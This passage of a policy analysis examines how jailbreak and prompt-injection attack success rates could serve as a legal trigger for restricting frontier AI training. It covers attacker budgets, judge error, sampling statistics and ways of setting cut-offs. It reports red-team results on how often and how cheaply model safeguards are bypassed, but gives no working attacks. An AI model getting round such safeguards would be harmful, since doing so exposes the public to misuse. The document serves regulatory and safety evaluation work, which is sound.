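The rates that developers publish in system cards, the reports released alongside new models, depend just as heavily on the attacker. The most detailed rates are for prompt injection, and GPT-5.6 Sol has at least three. In OpenAI's own tests, the model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company trained, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. It failed on an average of 3.77% of indirect attacks, where the instructions arrive in material such as an email or a web page. Schneier on Security reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. With a 5% limit, the model would pass OpenAI's two tests and fail Gray Swan's. The tests differ in their scenarios as well as their attackers, so the number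 of attempts can't explain the whole spread.

Even the one-shot rate depends on the attacker. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded. But in a coding environment, an adaptive attacker built by the same firm succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with added safeguards, according to VentureBeat. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attack patterns. If those patterns are fixed, as seems likely from the count, much of the difference may come from the attacker's ability to adapt, although the settings also differ.

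Comparisons between models are more informative when every model faces the same attackers. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, shows results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports.

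A regulator would have trouble tracking progress at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder gives figures for Claude Opus 4.5 at those three counts, but the published figures for a newer benchmark are for 1 and 15 attempts. According to TechFeed, the newer benchmark replaced an older one because Claude models had come close to the best possible score. The older benchmark was apparently the source of The Decoder's figures. Developers can choose which attempt counts to publish and change them when they change the test.

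### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the attacker's effort in time. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. This is consistent with the rise from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies reported.

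The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents the 40-fold increase as an improvement in safeguards between model generations. That reading is generous, because the comparison covers only two models in one field. Davies also reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes. Testers limited to one hour might therefore find no jailbreak for biological misuse but still break the same model's other safeguards well within the hour.

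Counting the hours an expert spends on an attack has an advantage over counting attempts because the hours include preparation. They also cover adaptive attacks, since the expert learns from each reply. But the number of hours needed depends on who the expert is, and it will fall as experts get better tools, even if the model stays the same.

At an assumed wage of $200 an hour, the seven hours of expert work in AISI's result would cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound for its two strongest models. The two results don't contradict each other, because AISI's figure comes from older models. But FAR.AI's lower bound applies to only one method of attack, and a real attacker would pick the cheapest method.

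### Defining the attacker in the rule

The example rule requires the same attack budget for every developer, and it now needs to state what that budget is. At a minimum, the rule has to settle these points:

- **Method:** whether attackers use a fixed set of attacks or may adapt them to the model.
- **Preparation:** how much time and money they may spend before the scored attempts, and whether they may practise on the model being tested.
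- **Attempts:** how many they get at each goal, and whether they may use what they learned from one goal on the next.
- **Knowledge and access:** what they know about the safeguards, and whether they see anything that an ordinary user would not.
- **People:** how many experts take part, with what experience and for how long.

A single budget would work poorly wherever the legislature set it. If the budget were low, a developer could pass the test by blocking well-known attacks. If it were very high, probably every current model would fail, given AISI's record, and the rule would amount to a standing ban on large training runs. Developers would also have little reason to improve, because a model that took seven hours to break would fail just like one that took ten minutes.

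The alternative is to test each model at several budgets. These three are invented:

| Budget | Attacker | Limit in each field |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A program with a fixed set of known jailbreaks | 100 attempts per goal |
| Medium | A program that adapts its attacks to the model | $20,000 of queries, including preparation |
| High | Three experts who know how the safeguards work | 40 hours each, including preparation |

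Suppose two models each have an attack success rate of 2% at the low budget, but at the medium budget the first rises to 4% and the second to 70%. The second developer has probably protected its model against known attacks and little else. A single test at the low budget would not reveal this. If the first model reached 60% at the high budget, the regulator would know that breaking it takes skilled people. That is a less urgent problem than a model that can be broken with a program anyone can run, and the law could treat it more leniently.

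Testing at three budgets costs more and gives a developer three chances to fail through bad luck. The statute would also have to specify which result triggers the restriction, since a developer might pass at one budget and fail at another. One option is to apply the 5% limit at the low and medium budgets and use the high-budget result only to decide how urgently a developer must make repairs. The low-budget test is cheap enough to repeat after every change to the safeguards, while the expert test could be run once for each flagship model.

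## Judging errors, sampling errors and the decision rule

After the attackers have used up their budget, a judge has to mark each of the thousands of responses as harmful or harmless. The testers then use those marks to estimate the model's true attack success rate, and the law has to define what estimate is enough to restrict training. A mistake at any of these steps can change whether training is restricted.

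### How judge errors change the measured rate

With 300 goals and 100 attempts at each, a test produces 30,000 responses. Reading them all carefully would cost too much, so testers usually employ another language model as the judge. It will sometimes flag a harmless response and sometimes miss a harmful one. Two rates describe its accuracy:

- the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags;
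- the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake.

As before, α is the model's true attack success probability. If each goal gets one attempt, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate testers should expect to measure is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose that α is 1%, the TPR is 95% and the FPR is 5%. Out of 1,000 responses, 10 are harmful and 990 are harmless. On average, the judge flags 9.5 of the harmful responses and 49.5 of the harmless ones, for a total of 59, or 5.9% of all responses. The model fails a 5% limit even though its true rate is 1%, and about five out of six flagged responses are harmless. False positives matter most for safe models because nearly all of their responses are harmless.

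The example rule's 100 attempts per goal make the problem worse. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, then a goal for which every attempt fails still has a 9.5% chance of counting as a success. Reducing that chance to 1% would take an FPR of about one in 10,000. In practice the errors are probably not independent, since most failed attempts end in plain refusals that are easy to judge. But to demonstrate an FPR that low, people would have to label about 30,000 harmless responses and find no false positives.

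A cheaper solution is for people to check every response that the judge flags. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of 30,000 responses, they would have about 600 extra responses to read. Checking would remove most false positives, but it would not catch the harmful responses that the judge missed.

### How accurate judges are

FAR.AI's judge is one of the better ones with published error rates. It consists of three automated evaluators, and a response counts as a success only if it passes all three. Timm and colleagues tested the judge on 600 responses labeled by their own red-teamers. It agreed with the red-teamers on 89% of responses, had a false positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks.

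With those error rates and one attempt per goal, a model with a true rate of only 3.6% would be expected to measure 5%. The equivalent figure differs between the example rule's three fields:

| Field | False-positive rate | Harmful responses missed | True rate that would measure as 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0% | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| Chemical | 7.6% | 19.0% | None; a perfectly safe model would measure 7.6% |
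| Cyber | 0% | 11.4% | 5.6% |

So a single 5% limit could be lenient in biology but impossible to meet in chemistry. The exact false positive rates are uncertain, because the chemical rate comes from 5 mistakes on 66 harmless responses and the biological rate from only 20 harmless responses.

These rates also depend on how the team chose and labelled the responses. For the two models easiest to jailbreak, it deliberately drew half the sample from responses the judge had flagged. If flagged responses were rarer in the full test, the sample overstates the FPR and understates the share of jailbreaks missed. For two stronger models, the team sampled at random and found 2 false positives in 200 responses. The team also rechecked the 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, and changed 18 of the human labels. It didn't recheck cases where the two agreed, so any mistakes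 they shared remain.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found judges less reliable. It tested four judges on responses from four open models under five kinds of attack, using 6,642 human labels. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Combining them into a panel didn't help much, because the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

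That doesn't mean automated judges get half of all responses wrong, because another judge had already flagged every response in the study, so the obvious refusals were missing. The labellers also counted a response as harmful if the model showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions would not work, whereas FAR.AI required specific, usable help. The study is still relevant to the example rule because an any-of-100 rate can depend on a few doubtful responses. In one comparison, an attack that made up to 10,000 tries per request had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. The study recommends that testers collect several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

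A judge may also be more accurate on one developer's model than on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. They also cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response, an error that was rare with other models. Writing style can be enough to cause such differences. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the output's style raised the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

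Small differences of this kind could decide a case near the cut-off. Suppose two developers' models each have a true rate of 3%, and the judge's TPR is 90% for both. If its FPR is 1% on the first model's responses and 4% on the second's, the expected measured rates are 3.7% and 6.6%. If the cut-off lies between those rates, only the second developer has to stop training.

### Correcting the rate

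If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for α:

corrected rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the first example this gives (5.9 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 1%, which is the true rate. To estimate the TPR and FPR, testers need a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out this approach and notes that a rate taken straight from an imperfect judge is generally biased.

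The accuracy of the correction depends on the calibration set. Suppose it contains 100 harmless responses and the judge flags 5 of them. The estimated FPR is 5%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2% to 11.2%. At the lower end, the corrected rate in the example would be 4% instead of 1%. At the upper end, it would be negative, which is impossible. The result is especially unstable if the judge is weak, because the formula divides by the difference between the TPR and FPR, which is then small.

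The calibration responses must also resemble those in the test, or the correction can give an impossible result, as it would for the MLCommons benchmark. Maple and colleagues report that the benchmark's judge, which they chose because it misses few unsafe responses even though it produces more false positives, wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. At that false positive rate, even models that never gave an unsafe response should have had a measured rate of about 37.9%. The benchmark's measured rate under attack was 18.65%, which the correction would turn into −42%.

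The judge must therefore have made fewer false positives in the benchmark than in the calibration set. That set contained 859 responses to attacks built from only 15 requests, and it may have had a larger share of ambiguous cases. The human labels also had problems. Nine reviewers agreed well on an initial 40 responses, but only one person labelled the rest.

A regulator would therefore need a new calibration set for each model and each field, drawn at random from the responses in the actual test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one calibration set between models if the judge's accuracy differs between them. It also notes that even a modest remaining bias can reverse the conclusion when two results are nearly tied. Such a bias could likewise put a model on the wrong side of the legal limit if its true rate is close to that limit.

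### Sampling error and three decision rules

Even with a perfect judge, the measured success rate is uncertain because testers try a limited number of goals. Suppose testers draw 300 goals independently from the bank and attackers achieve 12 of them. The estimate is 4%, but another 300 goals from the same bank would probably give a different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

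The Wilson interval is a standard choice for percentages near zero, and Timm and colleagues use it for their error rates. For a measured rate *p* on *n* goals, its two ends are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 12 successes on 300 goals, the interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%. The cut-off of 5% lies inside it, so the result is compatible with a model that satisfies the limit and with one that violates it.

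The law has to say what happens in such a case. It could use the measured rate alone, require the developer to show that the true rate is below 5%, or require the regulator to show that it is above 5%.

| Decision rule | Verdict for 12 of 300 | Successes on 300 goals that trigger the restriction | Who bears the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict if the measured rate is above 5% | Run may start (4%) | 16 or more | Both sides, about equally |
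| Restrict unless the upper end of the interval is below 5% | Run may not start (6.9%) | 8 or more | The developer |
| Restrict only if the lower end of the interval is above 5% | Run may start (2.3%) | 23 or more | The regulator and the public |

Both versions of the example rule imply the first approach. It is simple, but it passes a model with 15 successful attacks and fails one with 16, although the two results are almost the same evidence. Under the second approach, the developer of a fairly safe model has a reason to pay for a larger test, which narrows the interval. Under the third, a developer would prefer the smallest possible test. The best approach depends on how harmful it would be to wrongly stop a run compared with wrongly allowing one.

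Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, combine judge error and sampling error in a single test. They start from the assumption that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and they certify the model only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. This puts the doubt on the developer, as in the second rule. Instead of correcting the measured rate, they convert the limit into the rate that an imperfect judge would report for a model exactly at the limit:

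converted limit = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × limit.

With a TPR of 95%, an FPR of 5% and a legal limit of 5%, the converted limit is 9.5%. Evaluators then subtract a safety margin, which is larger when there are fewer goals or human labels. Suppose the test has 3,000 goals with one response each, and people have labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses to calibrate the judge. If evaluators accept a 5% risk of certifying a model whose true rate is at the legal limit, the margin is about 3.5 points, so the measured rate must be below 6.0%. The model from the first example, with a true rate of 1% and an expected measured rate of 5.9%, has roughly even odds of passing. If people label 1,000 harmless responses, the measured rate only has to be below 8.1%, and the model should pass comfortably.

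In this example, nearly all of the margin comes from uncertainty about the FPR, so spending money on human labels would narrow it far more than spending it on extra goals. The method relies on an approximation that becomes less precise when failures are rare or the calibration set is tiny, and the experiments covered toxic comments and ordinary safety data, not jailbreaks.

### How many goals a test needs

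The easiest case to calculate is a test in which no attack succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of no successes on *n* independent goals is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Once this falls below 5%, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than *p*.

| Rate that the test must rule out | Goals needed with no success |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A quick way to remember these figures is that *n* goals without a success rule out rates above roughly 3/*n*. (The Wilson interval leaves 2.5% in each tail and is stricter here. Its upper end falls below 5% only after 73 goals without a success.)

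A test with 59 goals is cheap to run but very strict, because a single success fails the model. A model with a true rate of 2% would pass only about 30% of the time. Allowing one success raises the required number of goals to 93. FAR.AI's test has 72 goals in each field, so it could rule out a rate of 5% in a field only if no goal was achieved.

The example rule requires 100 attempts at each goal, so 2,995 goals would require 299,500 attempts. At 5 cents per attempt, that would cost about $15,000 per field, which is trivial for a large developer. Writing the goals would be harder. For the 180 more technical goals in its test, FAR.AI had two outside experts rate each one for plausibility and potential harm. A regulator that wanted to rule out a rate of 0.1% would have to do almost 17 times as much of this work for every field.

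Testers may be tempted to make up the numbers by rewording the goals they already have. If five goals ask for the same thing in different words, a model that fulfils one will often fulfil the others, so the five provide less information than five unrelated goals. A common formula for the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

where *m* is the number of goals in each related group and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. If 300 goals consist of 60 groups of five and *r* is 0.5, the effective sample is only 100. A measured rate of 4% then has an interval of about 1.6% to 9.8%, instead of 2.3% to 6.9%.

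A published percentage can be based on very few distinct requests. The MLCommons baseline rate of 1.56% for violent crime matches 3 unsafe responses out of 192, and those 192 responses came from only 24 requests. Maple and colleagues identify the 24 requests per category as the smallest sample in their procedure and the easiest to enlarge.

### Repeated tests

The reworded example rule applies the 5% limit separately in three fields, which makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a model has a true rate of 4% in each field and is tested on 300 goals per field with a perfect judge. If the rule uses the measured rate alone, the chance of a false alarm is 15% in any one field and 39% in at least one of the three. If the regulator repeats the test every quarter with new goals, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is about 86%.

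Retests can also let an unsafe model pass. A model with a true rate of 6% has a 28% chance of passing a single test on 300 goals. If its developer could take five tests in one field and use the best result, the chance of passing at least once would be about 81%, even if the safeguards had not improved.

The usual protection against false alarms is to fix the number of tests in advance and require stronger evidence from each. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the total risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 12 tests a year and a total risk of 5%, each test is allowed a risk of about 0.4%. For retests, the law could let the regulator add the new results to the old ones if the developer hasn't changed the model or its safeguards. If the developer has changed either, the earlier results no longer apply, and the regulator should use new goals and require the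 upper end of the interval to be below 5%.

### How often the rule would trigger

The final table gives the chance that a single test in one field triggers the restriction. It assumes a perfect judge and independent goals, so real tests would be less reliable. "Measured" means the rule uses the measured rate alone. "Developer proves" means the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval must be below 5% for training to go ahead, and "regulator proves" means the lower end must be above 5% for the restriction to apply.

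With 300 goals, none of the three rules separates a 4% model from a 6% model well. The developer-proves rule stops the 4% model 91% of the time, while the regulator-proves rule lets the 6% model proceed 86% of the time. With 3,000 goals, the measured rate alone gives the right answer for both models at least about 99% of the time. A larger test does not help if the true rate is exactly 5%, because the measured rate is still almost as likely to be above the limit as not.

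| True rate | 300 goals: measured | 300 goals: developer proves | 300 goals: regulator proves | 3,000 goals: measured | 3,000 goals: developer proves | 3,000 goals: regulator proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | under 0.1% | 25% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 4% | 15% | 91% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 43% | 98% | 3% | 48% | 98% | 3% |
| 6% | 72% | over 99% | 14% | 99% | over 99.9% | 69% |
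| 8% | 97% | over 99.9% | 61% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

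## Ways to choose the cut-off

The calculations so far assume a 5% limit. A legislature could derive the limit from expected harm, copy the level that other developers already reach, compare each model with a baseline, or pick a round figure. These methods can produce very different limits.

### Deriving the limit from expected harm

In principle, the law should restrict training when the harm it would prevent is greater than the cost of the restriction. A simple estimate of one year's harm is

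expected harm = serious attempts × success rate × added chance of a completed attack × loss per attack.

The added chance is the amount by which the model's help raises the probability that an attacker carries out a real attack. It is usually small, because most people who obtain a dangerous answer still lack the materials or skill to use it, and some of the others would have managed without the model. If we set the expected harm equal to the cost of the restriction, we can solve for the success rate:

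break-even rate = cost of restriction / (serious attempts × added chance × loss per attack).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year seriously try to get help with an attack, that the help adds 1 in 10,000 to each person's chance of completing it, that a completed attack causes $100 billion of damage, and that restricting training costs $500 million a year. If every attempt got past the safeguards, the expected harm would be 1,000 × 0.0001 × $100 billion, or $10 billion a year. The break-even attack success rate is therefore $500 million / $10 billion, or 5%.

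Attempts have to be counted in the same unit as the success rate. The example rule uses an any-of-100 rate, so one serious attempt means a person's whole effort to get an answer, up to 100 conversations. Counting each conversation as a separate attempt would make the estimate of expected harm far too high.

The main weakness of this calculation is its uncertain inputs. Nobody knows the added chance precisely, and an error in it changes the result proportionally. The next table varies the added chance by a factor of 100 and holds the other inputs constant.

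| Added chance of a completed attack | Expected harm if every attempt succeeded | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | 0.5% |

If the number of attempts is also uncertain by a factor of 100, the break-even rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 500%. A value above 100% means the restriction would cost more than the harm it prevents, even if the model had no safeguards.

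A regulator who considers the three rows equally likely should average their added chances rather than use the middle row. The average is about 1 in 2,700, most of which comes from the highest value, and its break-even rate is 1.4%. Uncertainty about a potentially large risk is therefore a reason to set a stricter limit than the middle estimate suggests.

The formula also assumes that the restriction prevents all the harm. If attackers could switch to another company's model, so that the restriction prevented only a quarter of the harm, the break-even rate would rise from 5% to 20%. Since the example rule restricts the next model's training, the inputs should describe the harm the next model would do.

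### Risk estimates in practice

Other industries set limits on risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give two examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million, which leaves room for judgment in between. An AI law could also use two limits, restricting training when the attack success rate is above 10%, allowing it below 1%, and requiring a review in between.

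Numerical cut-offs from fields such as nuclear engineering are hard to copy for AI. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, notes that nuclear engineers can often work from historical failure rates. Estimates for advanced AI rest mostly on expert opinion, and the threat often comes from people who are trying to make the safeguards fail.

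*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) supplies nearly all the values the break-even formula needs for cyberattacks. It models nine attack scenarios, each with four inputs: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the inputs, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models playing the part of experts also produced estimates, which let the team cover the other scenarios. A simulation then combined the inputs into a distribution of annual damage.

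In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This makes the break-even formula harder to use, because it needs both of those quantities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their success probability describes the cyberattack, not the jailbreak, so an attack success rate would have to be added as a further input.

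The fullest proposal for turning such estimates into a threshold is *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. They criticise developers for treating thresholds as strict dividing lines between safe and risky models, and propose Bayesian networks instead. Each node in a network is an uncertain quantity, such as the quality of AI-written emails or the strength of a company's spam filter, and arrows show which quantities affect which others. Analysts give each node a probability distribution based on test results, incident data or expert opinion. When new evidence arrives for one node, the software recalculates the rest.

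Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their case study, in which attackers send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. They cite an experiment in which people clicked on 54% of AI-automated phishing emails and 12% of traditional ones. A toy calculation with these figures shows how an attack success rate could be used to estimate risk. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of both kinds of email, and attackers who fail to jailbreak the model send traditional ones. If jailbreaks succeed 5% of the time, the chance that an email gets past the filter and is clicked is 0.1 × (0.05 × 54% + 0.95 × 12%), or 1.4%. If they succeed 50% of the time, it is 3.3%. A tenfold increase in the attack success rate only slightly more than doubles the risk, because attackers can send traditional emails without a jailbreak.

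Jackson and colleagues' network is only an illustration, and a real one would contain many more nodes. They propose no numerical threshold and say that society has to decide what risk is intolerable, because statistics can't settle it. They also report that several older models produced convincing phishing pages without any jailbreak, so an attack success rate may matter little for phishing.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve, partly because companies would have an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. They suggest using risk estimates to help set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which are easier to measure, and relying mainly on those capability thresholds. A cut-off for attack success rates could work the same way. The regulator would use the break-even formula to find a rough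 range for the cut-off, and the developer would only have to meet a measured rate.

### Matching what other developers achieve

A legislature could instead base the cut-off on what the best developers have already achieved, as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard does. It requires a model to resist a defined set of known, easily found jailbreaks in fields that could lead to mass casualties or serious cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues justify the standard on the grounds that several developers already use publicly described defences that stop these attacks. A company whose model fails has therefore left out protection it could have used.

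The cut-off can be based on test results for several companies' models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, or for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The limit for universal jailbreaks could therefore be zero at the attack budget FAR.AI used.

The regulator could set the percentage in the example rule at a level that some developers have achieved. If four developers had any-of-100 rates of 2%, 4%, 12% and 30% (invented figures), two of them would already meet a limit of 4%. The regulator could cite those two in response to the objection that nobody can comply, which is harder to answer when the limit is derived from expected harm.

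Timm and colleagues write that failing the standard guarantees that a model's security is not state of the art, but meeting it does not guarantee that the model is secure. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, many other jailbreaks and every field outside its list. A failure could therefore justify restricting training, but a pass is weak evidence that training a more capable model would be safe.

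Comparing developers with their peers also doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable. If every developer had a rate of 30%, the limit would be 30%. If one company then improved its safeguards, the limit could fall and put its competitors in breach of the law even though they had changed nothing. Regulators would need to publish a new limit well in advance, especially as Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

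### Comparing with an earlier model or no safeguards

The law could also require a model to be no easier to attack than its predecessor. This method takes little work because it only compares two results on the same test. The results can be mixed, however, as they were for two versions of Grok tested by FAR.AI. Expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, the newer model had about as many as the older one or more, and the random search found more for it overall. A regulator would have to decide whether the improvement in biology outweighed the other results.

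Another baseline is the same model without its safeguards. If attackers achieve 90% of their goals without safeguards and 9% with them, the safeguards stop nine tenths of the attacks that would otherwise work. In the Claude Opus 4.6 tests, added safeguards reduced successful prompt injection by only about a quarter. This comparison helps test whether a safeguard works, but it is a poor legal limit because a 90% reduction can still leave a dangerous number of successes, and a developer whose underlying model already resists nearly every attack has little left to reduce.

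An earlier model used as the baseline may itself have been unsafe. Small allowances also add up. If each new model is allowed a success rate 10% higher than the last, a rate of 5% can rise to 13% after ten models. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep". Even a constant rate becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, because each successful jailbreak gives attackers better help.

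A fixed baseline, such as the risk in a particular year, would prevent this drift. The Forum objects that it could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. This objection is weaker against a law that binds every company, although it still applies to competitors abroad. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use inconsistent baselines, so a statute would have to specify one for all of them.

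### Picking a round number

The 5% in the example rule has no particular basis, and the same is true of many real limits. xAI's framework uses a criterion of 1 in 20. Jackson and colleagues mention two other round numbers in developers' policies. The AI company Magic set a threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain cyberattacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

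A limit chosen by judgment needs no risk model, and everybody can understand it. But nobody can explain why it should be 5% rather than 3% or 8%, so lobbyists can easily get it changed. The difference between nearby limits may not matter much, though, because a test with 300 goals can't reliably distinguish a true rate of 4% from one of 6%. A carefully derived limit of 4.7% would therefore be no better in practice than 5%.

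Legislators can check a round-number limit by using the break-even formula to calculate the harm it implies. If a restriction costs $500 million a year, a 5% limit is right only if a 100% jailbreak success rate would cause about $10 billion of expected harm. A legislator who thinks the harm would be closer to $500 billion should want a limit of 0.1%. People who disagree about the limit then have to say which input they dispute.

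A sensible procedure would be to use expected harm to find the right order of magnitude for the cut-off, check that at least two developers can meet it, and round the result. Comparisons with earlier models could then serve as a warning when a developer's attack success rate is rising but still under the limit.

### Small rates at large scale

Whatever percentage the legislature chooses, the number of successful attacks also depends on how many are attempted. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a million harmful requests would produce about 1,000 successes.

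Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this problem of scale. Developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day. If query *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer to *n* queries is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a successful attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A test of 1,000 such queries would almost certainly find no successful attacks.

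Their solution is to estimate *p* for each test query, even when the model refuses nearly every time, and to look at the riskiest queries. The highest *p* rises in a fairly regular way as the number of queries grows. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a chance of 1 in 10^6, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10^4, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. Testers could therefore use 1,000 queries to predict a serious weakness that so small a test would be unlikely to find directly.

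Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest queries in each small test and tried it on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader comparison of test sizes, the method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

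A factor of ten is good for a forecast across such a large gap, but too imprecise for a legal trigger. If the forecast is 2%, the true rate could be 0.2% or 20%. The experiments also mostly measured the probability of particular harmful phrases rather than useful instructions in general, and the attackers did not adapt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from another data set of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each. It used 30% of the queries to forecast the worst results among the remaining 70%, a much smaller extrapolation than from 900 to 90,000. For now, such forecasts would make more sense as a reason to order a larger test than to stop training.

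The number of attackers who benefit from a weakness also depends on how easily it spreads. Suppose a model passes the example rule with a rate of 4%, so that about 40 of 1,000 serious attempts a year succeed. If somebody then publishes a universal jailbreak that works on 80% of goals, the expected number rises to 800, and the news may attract more attackers. Timm and colleagues found that many of the expert-made jailbreaks worked in three or more fields, while those from the random search tended to work in only one. The rule should therefore include a separate trigger for universal jailbreaks, including those that outsiders find between official tests.

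### Dangerous capability and weak safeguards together

A high attack success rate does no harm if the model contains no dangerous knowledge. This example compares two invented models, using the earlier inputs of 1,000 attempts and a $100 billion loss. A small model has an attack success rate of 60%, but its help adds 1 in 10 million to an attacker's chance of causing the loss. A more capable model has a rate of 2%, and its help adds 1 in 1,000. The expected harm is $6 million for the small model and $2 billion for the capable one. A 5% limit would restrict the developer of the small model and leave the other developer free to train.

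FAR.AI's judge checks whether an answer is specific and relevant, but Timm and colleagues did not assess whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help. A model can therefore fail the test by giving detailed instructions that don't work.

Most developers' frameworks avoid the problem by using two thresholds in sequence, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A model first has to reach a capability threshold, meaning a level of skill that could enable extreme harm if the developer added no further safeguards. Only then does the developer ask whether the safeguards are good enough for release or further training. The example rule could adopt the same structure:

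> A developer may not start a training run above 10^26 operations while its current flagship model exceeds the capability threshold in chemical, biological or cyber misuse and has an any-of-100 attack success rate above 5% in the same field.

The trigger should require the dangerous skills and the weak safeguards to be in the same domain. Otherwise, a model with dangerous skills in biology and weak safeguards only in cybersecurity would trigger the restriction, even if nobody could misuse its knowledge of biology.

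Because the rule restricts training, the capability threshold should be lower than it would be for release. If the current model falls just short of being useful to a bioterrorist, its successor may well become useful to one during training, yet the two-part rule would not apply until the successor had become the flagship. Setting the threshold below the dangerous level would make the rule apply one model earlier.

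Murray and colleagues object that this kind of if-then rule never measures risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the reduction is enough. The two-part trigger has two cut-offs to justify, so the problem arises twice. It still seems clearly better than an attack success rate alone, which doesn't distinguish a toy model from a dangerous one.

### Open-weight models

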